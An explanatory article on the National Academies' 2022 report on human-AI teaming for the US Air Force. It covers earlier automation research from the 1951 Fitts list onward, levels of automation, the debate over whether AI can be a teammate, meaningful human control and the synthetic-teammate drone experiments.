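# The National Academies' 2022 report on human-AI teaming for the US Air Force

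## What the 2022 report is and how it was written

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) is a report on how people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems could work together in military command and control, and on the research the US Air Force would need first. A committee of eleven specialists wrote it for the Air Force Research Laboratory. They drew mainly on about forty years of research into how people deal with automated machines, much of it in aviation, and set 57 objectives for further work.

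The committee's central argument is that designers must treat a person and an AI system as a team, and plan the work of both so that each makes up for the other's limits. An AI system does well in situations that its programming or training data cover but may do badly in new ones, so people will have to manage it for the foreseeable future. But decades of research show that people monitor complex automation poorly. They misunderstand what it is doing and are slow to step in when it fails, so putting a person in charge does not reliably make up for the system's faults.

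The argument depends on both of its premises. Published experiments support the claim about people, but the claim about AI is a forecast. The committee offered it as its own judgement, based on faults in the software of the day (brittleness, unreliable perception, hidden biases and no grasp of cause and effect), and warned that the list of faults would probably change. If AI systems came to handle new situations well without help, it would matter much less that people monitor them badly. The committee also held that a person should in general have authority over the AI system on ethical as well as practical grounds, and the ethical grounds do not depend on how well the software performs.

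### What the Air Force asked for

The 711th Human Performance Wing requested the report. The wing is the part of the Air Force Research Laboratory that studies the performance and health of Air Force personnel. The laboratory planned to bring AI into future operations but doubted that designers could learn from existing research how to keep people effective in systems that included AI.

A change in how the US military plans to fight prompted the request. The military is moving toward multi-domain operations (MDO), which the committee defined as combinations of actions across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace, together with information and the electromagnetic spectrum. Commanders in these operations have to quickly make sense of data from all these domains at once. The military now calls the command side of MDO Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2).

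The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force, Navy, Army conduct first real world test of Advanced Battle* describes a three-day exercise in December 2019 in which target aircraft simulated a cruise missile threatening the United States. When sensors detected the threat, a new communications network passed the warning in quick succession to a destroyer in the Gulf of Mexico, Air Force and Navy fighters, an Army rocket-artillery unit, special forces on the ground and commanders at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Any of them might have had a part in the response, and someone had to decide which of them would.

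AI would be used at that point. Mark Draper (2021), a research lead at the wing, gave some notional examples in *711HPW/RH Targeted Overview for BoHSI*, the slides he prepared for the committee. An AI system might steer the network of sensors toward whatever the commanders most needed to know, or merge data from every domain into one picture of the battle and flag the uncertain parts. It might also draw up and rank possible courses of action for the commander to choose from.

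The formal statement of task, published on the National Academies' web page for the project, directed the committee to recommend research opportunities and design considerations for the wing's research agenda. The committee was to identify ways of designing military systems around human-AI teams, gaps in knowledge about such teams, and the research most likely to speed up the development of new capabilities. Its work fell within human-systems integration, the practice of building human needs and limits into a system's design, development and testing. Human-robot interaction and the pairing of crewed with uncrewed aircraft were outside its scope. The committee was also to put "the human effectiveness component" ahead of computer science and software, so its job was mainly to say what people need from an AI system rather than how engineers could build one.

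Draper's own requests were blunter. He pointed out that the Department of Defense, the Office of Naval Research and NATO had already listed the challenges in this field. If the committee meant to write another list, he wanted it to go "one step deeper", be specific, and explain which needs came first and why. He asked how far knowledge about human teams applies to teams that include AI, and what the arguments are for and against the comparison. He also asked for methods to keep a person an independent and creative judge of the plans an AI system proposes. The committee found that an AI system's accuracy directly affects the decisions of the person checking it, so nobody should treat that person as an independent judge. It called for research on the problem but offered no method ready for use.

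### The committee, the workshop and the review

*Human-AI Teaming* is a consensus study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the United States on scientific and technical questions. According to the National Academies, the committee of experts for such a study writes down what its members agree the evidence supports, and independent reviewers examine the draft. The finished text becomes the institution's position on the questions in the statement of task, unlike the proceedings of a workshop, where each statement represents only the view of the person who made it.

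The committee started in May 2021 and had nine months to deliver a formal report. Its chair, Mica Endsley, is a former chief scientist of the Air Force and a leading researcher on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, what it means and what will happen next. The other ten members came mostly from human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and systems) and neighbouring fields such as cognitive engineering, human-computer interaction and organisational psychology. The committee also had expertise in AI and military operations. Missy Cummings, for instance, had flown fighters for the US Navy before she became a professor of engineering.

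Several members had produced research that the committee went on to assess, so it was partly judging the importance of its own members' questions. The committee took its definitions of situation awareness and of trust from earlier work by Endsley and by another member, John Lee. It also recommended more research on Playbook, a method of directing automation by choosing from a set of prepared behaviours. The biographies printed by the National Academies list Christopher Miller, a committee member, as one of Playbook's creators. The military also funds research in the field, and the same biographies name the Department of Defense as the main funder of Nancy Cooke's work. These ties are unsurprising in a small specialism that grew up around aircraft and weapons, and they do not make the findings wrong.

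The committee reviewed the literature, met online, and held a virtual workshop on July 28 and 29, 2021. The statement of task had called for a workshop as the primary source of information, but the committee said that existing research on automation largely shaped its work. The published agenda lists seventeen invited speakers in six sessions, each led by a committee member. Draper opened the workshop for the sponsor. Researchers from universities, NASA, the Army and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) followed, including Christopher Wickens on complacency and Ben Shneiderman on human-centred AI. Only one session, with two speakers, covered the state of AI itself.

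Nine outside reviewers, named in the prepublication copy, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), then read the draft. Most worked in human factors, psychology or cognitive science, as the committee did, and one, Jamie Gorman of the Georgia Institute of Technology, had also spoken at the workshop. Julie Shah, who runs a robotics group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came from engineering. The Academies did not show the reviewers the final draft or ask them to endorse the conclusions. Two other experts, Robert Sproull and Julie Ryan, oversaw the review and checked that the committee had considered every comment.

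The National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work* keeps reviewers anonymous to the committee during the review and bars the sponsor from seeing a report before the review ends. It also forbids later revision, apart from minor corrections of fact soon after publication. If the science changes, the Academies may commission a new study instead.

### Automation, autonomy and AI

The National Academies define automation as technology that performs tasks independently, without continuous input from an operator. An autopilot that holds a set altitude is one example. The committee also quoted a 1997 definition by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who described automation as a machine performing a function that a person used to perform. They thought the word's meaning changes over time, because people stop thinking of a job as a human one once machines have done it for long enough.

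The committee described autonomous systems as able to respond to situations that their designers did not program or foresee. Such systems can partly direct their own behaviour and make decisions in a person's place. Autonomy comes in degrees, and a partially autonomous system still needs a person to act or give input at some points. The committee did not strictly separate autonomy from automation, since it also called a task autonomous when a machine performs all of it, however simple the machine.

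The committee first defined AI broadly, as systems meant to carry out human-like intellectual processes, such as reasoning, generalising and learning from experience. This definition covers both programs that follow hand-written rules and neural networks that learn from data. In the body of the report, the committee used a narrower working definition of AI as highly capable automation for perceptual and cognitive tasks. It added that many AI systems fell short of the abilities claimed for them.

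That working definition treats AI as a kind of automation, so the committee could apply earlier research on autopilots and alarm systems without waiting for new experiments. The committee acknowledged that many of its findings rest on this older research, and it added research objectives where AI, especially machine learning, raised problems that earlier automation did not. But until someone tests it on a system that changes as it learns, a finding about a device with fixed behaviour is only a reasonable guess about such a system.

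In their glossary, the National Academies adopted a 2007 definition of a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the AI system a "teammate" in any fuller sense.

### Five effects on people and four conditions for a gain

The committee listed five effects of automation on the people who use or oversee it, and expected all five to persist with AI.

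- People often misunderstand how automation works, even after long experience with it, and so form wrong expectations of what it will do. Their mental workload also often rises when they go from doing a task themselves to doing it through a machine.
- Automation tends to leave people with too little to do and then with too much. While it runs well they grow bored or turn to other things, and from time to time the workload jumps past what they can manage. The committee called this the irony of automation, after a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge.
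- People who oversee automation have poorer situation awareness than people who do the task by hand. They are slower to notice that something has gone wrong and slower to understand it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.
- Advice from an automated system biases decisions. Correct advice can improve a person's performance, but when the advice is wrong, the person becomes more likely to make the same error.
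- Manual skills fade without practice, and newcomers who only ever oversee a machine may never acquire them. The committee thought this loss especially dangerous if a cyber attack compromised the system, or if an enemy created a situation that the automation did not suit.

These effects can occur together. When the workload peaks, the person who has to take over from a failing system may be out of practice, have lost track of the situation and have just received bad advice.

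The committee did not expect a person and an AI system together to outperform either one alone unless people could understand and predict what the system does, trust it neither too much nor too little, make accurate decisions when using its output, and control it in a timely and suitable way. Planners commonly assume that the combination will perform better.

Three of the conditions directly address effects on the list: understanding addresses confusion, accurate decisions address biased advice, and timely control addresses the out-of-the-loop problem. No condition covers manual skill, although a person who cannot do the task by hand will struggle to take control of it. In the committee's judgement, the conditions are necessary for a gain but do not guarantee one. The standard is also demanding, since a team that did better than the unaided person but worse than the AI system alone would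 not meet it.

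## Earlier National Research Council and Air Force work on automation in aviation, 1951–2015

The research on automation behind the 2022 report goes back to a 1951 study of air traffic control. Researchers at first asked which tasks a machine should do and which a person should keep. Later they asked how much of a task to automate and which parts, and by 2015 the Air Force was asking how control might pass back and forth between people and machines during a mission. Much of this work came from the National Research Council (NRC), which conducted most of the National Academies' studies until 2015.

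### The 1951 report and the Fitts list

The Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning new equipment for American air traffic control, paid for the first of these reports. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951) proposed a long-range programme of research on the people who would use the equipment. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited the report, but ten psychologists wrote it together and chose not to credit individual contributions. Fitts had earlier led the Psychology Branch of the Aero Medical Laboratory at Wright Field. That branch was renamed several times and became part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, which commissioned the 2022 report.

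Controllers at the time held arriving aircraft in stacks and usually moved them down one layer and one aircraft at a time. Delays occasionally reached several hours. Fitts and colleagues thought engineers could improve the system either by making control fully automatic and leaving a person chiefly to monitor it, or by keeping people in charge and giving them better equipment for analysing, sending and displaying data. To help planners choose, the group compared what people and machines do well.

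In their summary they named six abilities in which people appeared to surpass the machines of the day: detection, perception, improvisation, long-term storage, induction (reasoning from particular cases to a general rule) and memory. Machines appeared to surpass people in speed, power, routine work, short-term storage, deduction and doing several things at once. The list in the body of the report replaces memory with judgement and combines speed with power, so later writers usually count eleven statements. These writers call it the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at").

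*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951) left open how to divide work between people and machines. Its first research objective was to find out how the two compare on the critical tasks of air traffic control, because planners had few rules for deciding when to build a machine for a job. The research was meant to establish what standard of performance to expect from people on each task, how much individuals differ and how much training the work requires. It was also meant to produce a measure of human performance that would allow a fair comparison with a particular machine. Without such a measure, a planner might know that people are generally good at perception but not whether a controller or a computer would do better at a given radar screen.

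Fitts and colleagues were wary of the fully automatic design and advised "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down. They thought engineers should seriously consider having machines monitor people instead and prevent dangerous mistakes. Morris Viteles, who chaired the NRC committee responsible for the report, wrote in the foreword that some readers might question whether people are such poor monitors, and that researchers already had the methods to find out.

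By 2022 researchers had done many of those experiments, and the National Academies committee agreed with the 1951 report. The Air Force had also built a machine of the opposite kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over a fighter's controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The committee noted that the system had been credited with saving several lives but might also make pilots complacent.

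The main reason for keeping people in the system was their flexibility. A well-trained operator can usually adapt to new equipment, a sudden failure or an unforeseen problem. Fitts and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to test systems until they broke down. A system that did slightly better than another in light traffic might collapse in heavy traffic, while the other kept handling at least some of the load. The 2022 committee relied on the same flexibility when it argued that people must handle situations outside an AI system's training.

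The 1951 programme had nine objectives and 21 problem areas. In an informal poll, ten people who had worked on the report gave high ratings to visual displays and to the limits on how much information a person can handle. But the report concluded that nobody could set firm priorities without knowing the sponsor's plans and budget. Draper had a similar worry in 2021, when he asked the new committee to explain which research needs came first.

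### Why dividing tasks by a list fell short

A designer who follows the Fitts list divides a job into tasks and assigns each to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. But automating some tasks changes the ones that remain. Once a machine does the routine work, the person has to monitor it, and Fitts and his colleagues doubted in 1951 that people could do this well. Comparing abilities on the original tasks does not reveal this problem.

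Sidney Dekker and David Woods made this objection in a 2002 article, "MABA-MABA or abracadabra?", which the 2022 committee cited. They argued that designers cannot replace a person with a machine at one task and expect the rest of the work to stay the same. They thought designers should instead ask how people and machines would coordinate.

The list is also dated, because Fitts and colleagues compared people with the machines of 1951. Computers have since become much better at long-term storage and perception, both of which it listed as human strengths. Thomas Gordon, one of the report's reviewers, made the more basic objection that what people do depends on more than the information they receive. He warned against using the machine as the only model of human behaviour.

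Researchers still use the Fitts list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* explains this by testing the list against six criteria for judging scientific theories, including plausibility and explanatory adequacy. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, returned to it in an experiment on dividing a physical task between a person and a robot. Neither use conflicts with the objection by Dekker and Woods, because a general statement about people and machines can be plausible and still be a poor guide to a particular design.

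The National Academies committee drew on work by Emilie Roth and colleagues to describe a better method. Designers would first analyse the demands of the work and then try out different ways of sharing it. They would trace how each party depends on the others in routine and unexpected conditions, and then compare the alternatives. The committee found few engineering methods that could do this in enough detail, so designers still had no established replacement for the Fitts list after seventy years.

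### Ten levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank changed the question from who does a task to how much of it the machine does. Their 1978 report for the Office of Naval Research, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, dealt with underwater machines that a person operates from a distance with a computer's help. They set out ten levels of automation. In the form that later became standard, the levels are roughly these:

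1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
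8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters because, if the person is distracted and does nothing, a level 5 system waits while a level 6 system goes ahead. From level 7 upwards, the person cannot stop an individual action in advance. They have at most on-the-loop control, which means they can still switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards.

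Sheridan called the person's job in such systems supervisory control. In a 1976 definition that the National Academies quote, the supervisor sets the overall goals, watches whether operations are going as they should, works out what is wrong when they are not, and intervenes. Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson had used the term in 1934, before computers, for the division of work among people in a production team. The 2022 committee held that "supervisory control" and "levels of automation" only described how person and machine might share the work, and complained that later readers had wrongly taken the terms to imply a contest between the two.

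The scale was more precise than the Fitts list, and designers could use it to describe arrangements between full manual control and full automation. But it mainly covered choosing and carrying out actions. A computer that predicts a collision but offers no advice would be rated level 1, even though it helps a controller a great deal.

### The air traffic panel and the four stages of a task

In the 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration was planning to automate more of air traffic control, and an NRC panel chaired by Christopher Wickens studied how this would affect controllers. The panel's first report, *Flight to the Future* (1997), examined the existing system and the people who ran it. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) then addressed how far automation should go.

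The panel favoured extensive automation for collecting, combining and presenting information. It thought a computer could make decisions that involved little uncertainty or risk, but that when the uncertainty and risk were greater, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4 on the list above.

Its main concern was recovery from failure. Automation might allow controllers to handle more aircraft flying closer together, but they would have less time to act if it failed. They might also be out of practice and have a poorer picture of the traffic. Good performance on ordinary days would therefore not show that a system was safe, much as the 1951 report had argued when it called for testing systems to the point of breakdown.

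Wickens and Raja Parasuraman, who were both editors of the 1998 report, joined Sheridan to publish a more general model in 2000. They separated four stages of a task, based on a simple account of how people process information:

- Information acquisition is the sensing and collecting of data.
- Information analysis is the work of combining the data and predicting what will happen.
- Decision and action selection is the choice among possible responses.
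- Action implementation is carrying out the choice.

Each stage can have its own level of automation. Suppose two airliners are approaching the same point at the same altitude. In the first stage, radar and signals from the aircraft supply their positions, speeds and altitudes. A simple system displays this information for every aircraft in the area, and a more automated one highlights these two.

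The second stage is to work out whether two aircraft's paths conflict. A controller can do this by looking at the screen, or a computer can project both paths forward and warn that the aircraft will pass too close together in eight minutes.

The third stage is choosing what to do. One aircraft could descend, or the other could turn or slow down. The computer might list these options, recommend the descent, or choose it without the controller's input. In the fourth stage, the controller can read the instruction to the pilot over the radio or press a key to have the computer send it to the cockpit.

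A system that followed the 1998 panel's advice would automate the first two stages heavily. In the third stage, it would only recommend the descent, so a controller who knew that another pilot had just reported severe turbulence at the lower altitude could turn one of the aircraft instead. Once she approved the message, the system could send it automatically. Assigning a single level of automation to the whole system would hide these differences between stages.

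Although the stages are separate, the controller still depends on the machine. If the system misses an aircraft in the first stage, its prediction and advice will both be wrong, and the controller may have no other source of information that would reveal the error. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore asked designers to judge each proposed level of automation first by its likely effects on the person, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

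The National Academies committee later gave similar advice about AI. It expected the most benefit, and the fewest out-of-the-loop problems, from AI that combines large, varied data sets to help people understand events. AI that advises on decisions might help if people could easily see the basis for the advice. AI that performs a whole function, from gathering data to acting, would leave people furthest out of the loop. The committee credited this advice to experiments on levels of automation and did not mention the 1998 panel.

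### The dispute over levels

Levels of automation became a standard tool, but some researchers came to think they did more harm than good. Dekker and Woods had included them in their 2002 criticism. In a 2012 study, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Department of Defense, urged the department to stop organising its thinking about autonomy around levels. Robin Murphy, who helped lead the study, spoke at the National Academies' workshop in 2021.

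The National Academies committee summarised critics' complaints that the scales had no scientific basis or practical use, fixed the division of work in advance, and treated people and machines as interchangeable. It stated that David Kaber and Mica Endsley had refuted these claims in two 2018 articles. They argued that levels give an exact meaning to the vague word "semi-autonomous" and let researchers study systematically how automation affects people. They added that a system's level can change during operation, and that designers have to choose how to share control whether or not they use a scale.

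"Refuted" is too strong. The reply answers the complaint about a fixed division of work, and the experiments show that levels are useful in research. It answers the complaint about interchangeability less fully, since a scale still describes sharing as the transfer of steps from one party to the other. Endsley also chaired the committee, so the committee was endorsing its own chair's side of an ongoing debate.

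Committee members also disagreed about the scales. Christopher Miller, another member, had published a 2018 article on what even good scales lose by dividing a continuous range into separate levels. The National Academies cite it in Research Objective 6-1, which calls for a more detailed understanding of how people and AI systems can share tasks. The committee therefore kept the scales but accepted that they leave out much of what a designer needs to know.

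### Civil aviation in 2014

The 1998 panel had mostly considered tools for air traffic controllers. In 2014, an NRC committee published *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation*, a study requested by NASA. The report examined aircraft and air traffic systems that would need less and less human involvement of any kind, which it called "increasingly autonomous" systems.

The committee described three kinds of barriers. The technical barriers included cybersecurity, unreliable sensing and perception, system complexity, and the difficulty of fitting people and machines together. The regulatory barriers were a certification process that did not suit such systems and unmanned aircraft's limited access to the airspace. The third kind was legal and social.

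Systems that learn posed a particular problem for certification. Regulators traditionally certify aviation software by showing that it responds correctly and predictably to the conditions it will meet. An adaptive system changes its behaviour with experience, and a nondeterministic system may respond differently to the same input, so a successful test is weaker evidence of how either will behave later.

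The 2014 committee proposed eight research projects and considered four of them the most urgent and difficult. The first was to find ways to describe and limit the behaviour of adaptive and nondeterministic systems throughout their working lives. Another was to let aircraft and other systems operate for long periods without continuous human oversight. Of the remaining two, one dealt with modelling and simulation and the other with methods of verification, validation and certification.

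The second group of four projects, which the committee still rated as high priority, covered human roles, trust, safety and efficiency, and unconventional development methods such as open-source software. The project on roles was to work out how the jobs of pilots, controllers and other staff should change as machines took on more work. The committee expected people and machines to work together in ways that nobody had yet identified.

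The earlier committee used "trust" to mean the confidence of everyone with a stake in aviation, including regulators and the public. It considered certification necessary for this confidence but not sufficient. The 2022 committee focused more on one person's trust in one system, and on the danger of too much trust as well as too little.

The 2014 committee made long operation without continuous oversight a research goal and wanted methods that would make it safe, whereas the 2022 committee concentrated on keeping people effective. Civil aviation also differs from military command because an airline does not normally face an enemy trying to create situations its software cannot handle.

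### *Autonomous Horizons* and the 2022 report

Endsley wrote the first volume of *Autonomous Horizons*, subtitled *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, in 2015, while she was the Air Force's chief scientist. She expected autonomous systems to work alongside Air Force personnel rather than replace them, and much of the volume dealt with how people would understand, trust and direct such systems.

The National Academies cite the volume for part of their definition of autonomous systems. They also cite it for the requirement that AI be reliable across a broad range of missions and work smoothly within a much larger set of military systems and human operations.

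The idea of flexible autonomy carried over more clearly into the 2022 report. Under flexible autonomy, the level of automation for a task can change during a mission, either by the person's choice or by rules in the software. In Research Objective 6-4, the National Academies committee cited the 2015 volume and asked when such a change should happen, who should start it and how the handover should work.

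In a 2021 review, Gloria Calhoun found that performance and workload were generally better when people changed the level of automation themselves than when the system did so, although few studies had compared the two. The National Academies also noted that people may be too busy to make the change when they most need it.

A second idea, granularity of control, is how detailed a person's instructions to the system must be. The person may have to control a drone manually or program the details of its task. With Playbook, the person chooses a prepared behaviour, such as searching an area. With goal-based control, the person states only what the drone should achieve. The National Academies cite the 2015 volume for the general concept and for goal-based control.

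Broad instructions were attractive because they save work. The 2022 committee warned that when a person delegates a long series of tasks in one instruction, their situation awareness may fall and they may be less likely to notice that something has gone wrong. The committee called for more study of this effect in Research Objective 6-6.

Direct citations document the influence of *Autonomous Horizons* on the 2022 report, and Endsley's part in both works strengthens it. The report's figure showing how its topics fit together is based on a model she published in 2017. Because she contributed to both works, their agreement is not independent confirmation of either. The report's reference list gives the 2015 volume of *Autonomous Horizons* the wrong subtitle, *The Way Forward*, which belongs to a 2019 sequel by Greg Zacharias, her successor as chief scientist.

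### Which NRC reports the committee cited

The 2022 report's reference list contains the 1951 air traffic report and three other NRC reports. *Workload Transition* (1993) concerns sudden changes in a crew's workload, which the committee counted among its five effects of automation. *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007) covers design and testing, and *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) covers research teams. The list omits the air traffic reports of 1997 and 1998 and the civil aviation report of 2014.

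The air traffic panel's work nevertheless reached the committee through the people involved. The 2022 report lists twenty works with Parasuraman, Sheridan or Wickens as first author, including their joint 2000 paper and Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report. Wickens also spoke at the 2021 workshop. This is good evidence that the committee knew the four-stage model and the thinking behind it, but it doesn't show that anyone consulted the panel's reports.

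The 2014 and 2022 committees were both concerned about trust, systems that learn, and how to test software that does not always behave the same way. Nothing in the 2022 report's reference list suggests that the second committee took these concerns from the first, and anyone who studied autonomous systems in those years would have encountered the same problems.

The 1951 report's influence on the 2022 study is harder to judge. The committee cited it, and the laboratory that paid for the study has an institutional link to Fitts. But the committee supported its own warning about monitoring with experiments from later decades, and could have reached that conclusion without reading Fitts.

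## Whether an AI system can be a teammate

The 2022 report treats a person and an AI system as a team. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks this is a mistake because the word "teammate" misleads people who use or design AI systems. The committee described his objection in the report and replied to it.

The National Academies use a 1992 definition by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, in which a team is a group whose members depend on one another, have their own roles and responsibilities, and work together toward a particular goal. Roles can differ in the work itself, as when one person flies an aircraft and another navigates, or in authority, as when the pilot has the final say. The committee thought a team differed from a group mainly in its members' different roles and dependence on one another. People who each report to an officer and receive separate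 orders are therefore not a team, even if they all serve the same mission.

### A rifle, a search dog and an AI planner

The National Academies exclude rifles, helmets and maps from the team, even though a soldier may rely heavily on a rifle, because such tools have no interdependent capabilities and share no understanding with the soldier. The committee added that a team member needs some autonomy, and that the degree of autonomy depends on the task. For example, a soldier who may act only on an order has little autonomy for that action, while a spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode when it detects a fault has a lot.

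A search dog meets the criteria for a teammate without having to search the way a person would. The handler decides where to search and the dog finds people by scent, so each contributes something the other cannot. Rescue workers used both dogs and drones after an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021.

It is less clear that the dog shares the handler's goal. The committee noted that researchers credit animals with a theory of behaviour rather than a theory of mind. A dog can learn what its handler's actions mean without attributing beliefs to the handler. If this is enough to make a dog a teammate, an AI system does not need to understand a mission as a person does. Nancy Cooke, a committee member who studies teams, told the podcast MINDWORKS that she had been talking to people in the military's working-dog and marine-mammal programmes for ideas about AI design.

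The same AI planner could be a tool in one headquarters and a team member in another, depending on how people use it. If it only ranks courses of action when a commander asks, it is a tool, like a map. Another headquarters might make the planner responsible for keeping the plan up to date. There it prompts the commander to say which of two targets matters more, and alerts the logistics officer that a new route will leave a unit short of fuel. The officers and the planner need information from each other to do their jobs, so the planner meets the criteria for a team member.

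The committee thought existing systems fell well short of what an effective teammate must do, and it wanted designers to use the criteria as a target.

### Shneiderman's objection and the committee's reply

The dispute is older than the current generation of AI. Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated an early version of it at two conferences. Shneiderman favoured predictable interfaces that people control directly, while Maes expected people to delegate work to software agents that learn their preferences.

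Shneiderman later argued, in an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI* published as *Hitting the Books*, that human teammates are very different from computers. He doubted that designers could deliver the perfect teammate the word suggests, and asked whether users would end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He preferred names such as supertools, active appliances and tele-bots, his term for devices that a person controls. These names still suggest a helpful machine, but make clear that it serves the person's goals.

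According to SF Magazine's *Robots aren't fellow travelers*, the word "teammate" also seems to encourage designers to imitate human abilities when they could be using the distinctive abilities of computers. The magazine reports a warning from Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan that people who treat human-like robots as teammates may grow attached to them, expect them to take responsibility, and misjudge what they are suitable for.

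The committee accepted that these arguments had merit but kept the word. It rejected the idea that every team member must be human, since military teams already include animals. It also denied that teammates must be equal in ability, responsibility or authority. In its view, control is separate from membership, and how much control one member has over another depends on the mission or task. The committee agreed with Shneiderman that designers should not give an AI system human-like features, because people already tend to treat machines as if they were human.

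The committee argued that designers who think of an AI system as a teammate can draw on more than thirty years of research into how members of human teams support each other and adapt when conditions change. It also cited work suggesting that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable.

The reply shows that someone can call an AI system a teammate without contradiction. But Shneiderman worried about what people will expect when they hear the word, and a careful definition in a report will not change the expectations of an operator who never reads it. A researcher could test the word's effect by giving two groups the same system, describing it as a teammate to one and as a tool to the other, and comparing what they expect of it and how they use it. The committee cited no such experiment in its reply.

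The committee proposed a measure that would help, the over-promise rate. It is the number of situations in which a system falls short of what people expected, divided by the number of relevant situations. If people expect a planner to flag every conflict between two units' routes, and it fails to do so in 6 of 40 exercises, the rate is 0.15. The committee pointed out that either a better system or lower expectations would reduce the rate. If Shneiderman is right, calling the planner a supertool would reduce the rate without any change to the software.

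The claim that control is separate from membership is correct by definition, since a co-pilot is a full member of a crew that the captain commands. In practice the two are harder to separate, because a team member needs some autonomy, and the more a system does without instructions, the fewer of its actions a person can correct in advance. Tsamados and colleagues (2024) reviewed ways to control AI, with examples from defence, and count human-machine teaming as one of the two main approaches, alongside supervisory control. On that view, choosing to organise the work as a team is partly a decision about control.

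Both sides agree that humans should be in charge. Shneiderman (2020) argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that good design can combine high automation with high human control, and the committee cited this work in support of human authority. The two sides now disagree mostly about whether calling AI a teammate leads to better designs and more realistic expectations among users.

Later contributions have not settled whether an AI system can be a teammate. In ASU News' *AI as teammate* (2024), Cooke repeated that an AI teammate has its own roles and responsibilities, and added that it can be a good or bad teammate. Bruni and colleagues, who build human-machine systems, found the choice between "tool" and "teammate" "quite sterile" because it ignores the conditions of real work. They proposed "sidekick", a word Shneiderman had warned against.

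### Human authority and meaningful control

The committee gave an ethical and a practical reason for putting a person in charge of the team. The ethical reason was that people are legally and morally responsible for their actions, and the practical reason was that they work better when they are closely engaged in a task. The practical reason is weaker, because a person can be fully engaged in a task without having authority over it. The ethical reason requires the person to have real control, because otherwise an officer would have to answer for actions she could not prevent.

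A 2012 Department of Defense directive, which the National Academies quote, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they need not control it from moment to moment. The committee thought this concern about human judgment extended well beyond weapons, because in multi-domain operations a decision to use force may follow from the output of an AI system that only sorted sensor data or ranked plans.

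The committee turned to a NATO working group for an account of what control requires. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over lethal autonomous weapons, and the group applied it to military AI in general. In the group's 2019 report, Boardman and Butcher defined it as the ability to make timely, informed choices that influence AI systems and so allow the best possible operational outcome. They concluded that a person has meaningful control only with all of the following:

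- freedom of choice
- the ability to affect what the system does
- enough time to engage with the system and change its behaviour
- sufficient understanding of the situation
- the ability to predict what the system will do and how the environment will affect it

Suppose an AI system will send a drone toward a suspected missile launcher in ten seconds unless the commander vetoes the flight. She is free to veto it, but ten seconds is probably too short for her to check whether the launcher is real or to work out what the drone will do if it loses its signal, so the veto doesn't give her meaningful control.

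These conditions do not require a person to approve every action. The National Academies' *Ensuring human control over AI infused systems* (2022), an essay on the Academies' website, describes control over different periods of time. NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles on their own, while controllers on Earth choose the longer-term destinations and deal with equipment failures. Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, goes further and argues that a system's autonomy always has limits, much as Herbert Simon argued that human rationality does.

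This arrangement works well for the rover because people on Earth seldom have to respond immediately to a mistake in the next few metres. The NATO conditions are hardest to meet when a commander is under attack and may have only seconds to exercise her judgement.

### The synthetic-teammate experiments

The committee's best direct evidence about AI teammates came from a simulated drone crew. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reported experiments in which three crew members had to photograph ground targets during 40-minute missions. The pilot controlled the drone's heading, altitude and speed, the navigator planned the route, and the photographer operated the camera. They communicated only by text chat.

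To take a good photograph, the crew had to exchange information in a set order. The navigator told the pilot about the next target, and the pilot and photographer agreed on a suitable altitude and speed. The photographer then told the others whether the picture was good. Since none of them could finish the job alone, the crew met the definition of a team.

To test the effect of expectations, researchers in one experiment told ten crews that their pilot was synthetic and ten others that the pilot was a person at another site. In fact, a person always filled the role. The two groups' mission scores did not differ detectably, but crew members told that the pilot was synthetic agreed more strongly that it was a good team member and were keener to work with it again. They also sent their teammates more suggestions (696, against 511 in the other crews), although this difference was not statistically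 reliable across all the missions together.

A description changed how people judged a pilot, which gives some support to Shneiderman's concern about words. The support is limited because the researchers compared "synthetic" with "human" rather than "teammate" with "tool". Also, 90 percent of the people in the synthetic condition later said they had suspected the pilot was human, though the researchers thought their question had prompted some of these answers.

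The main experiment used an actual synthetic pilot, which the Air Force Research Laboratory had built with ACT-R, a software framework for simulating human thought. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It still could not process everything people might type, so the researchers gave its teammates a template for their messages.

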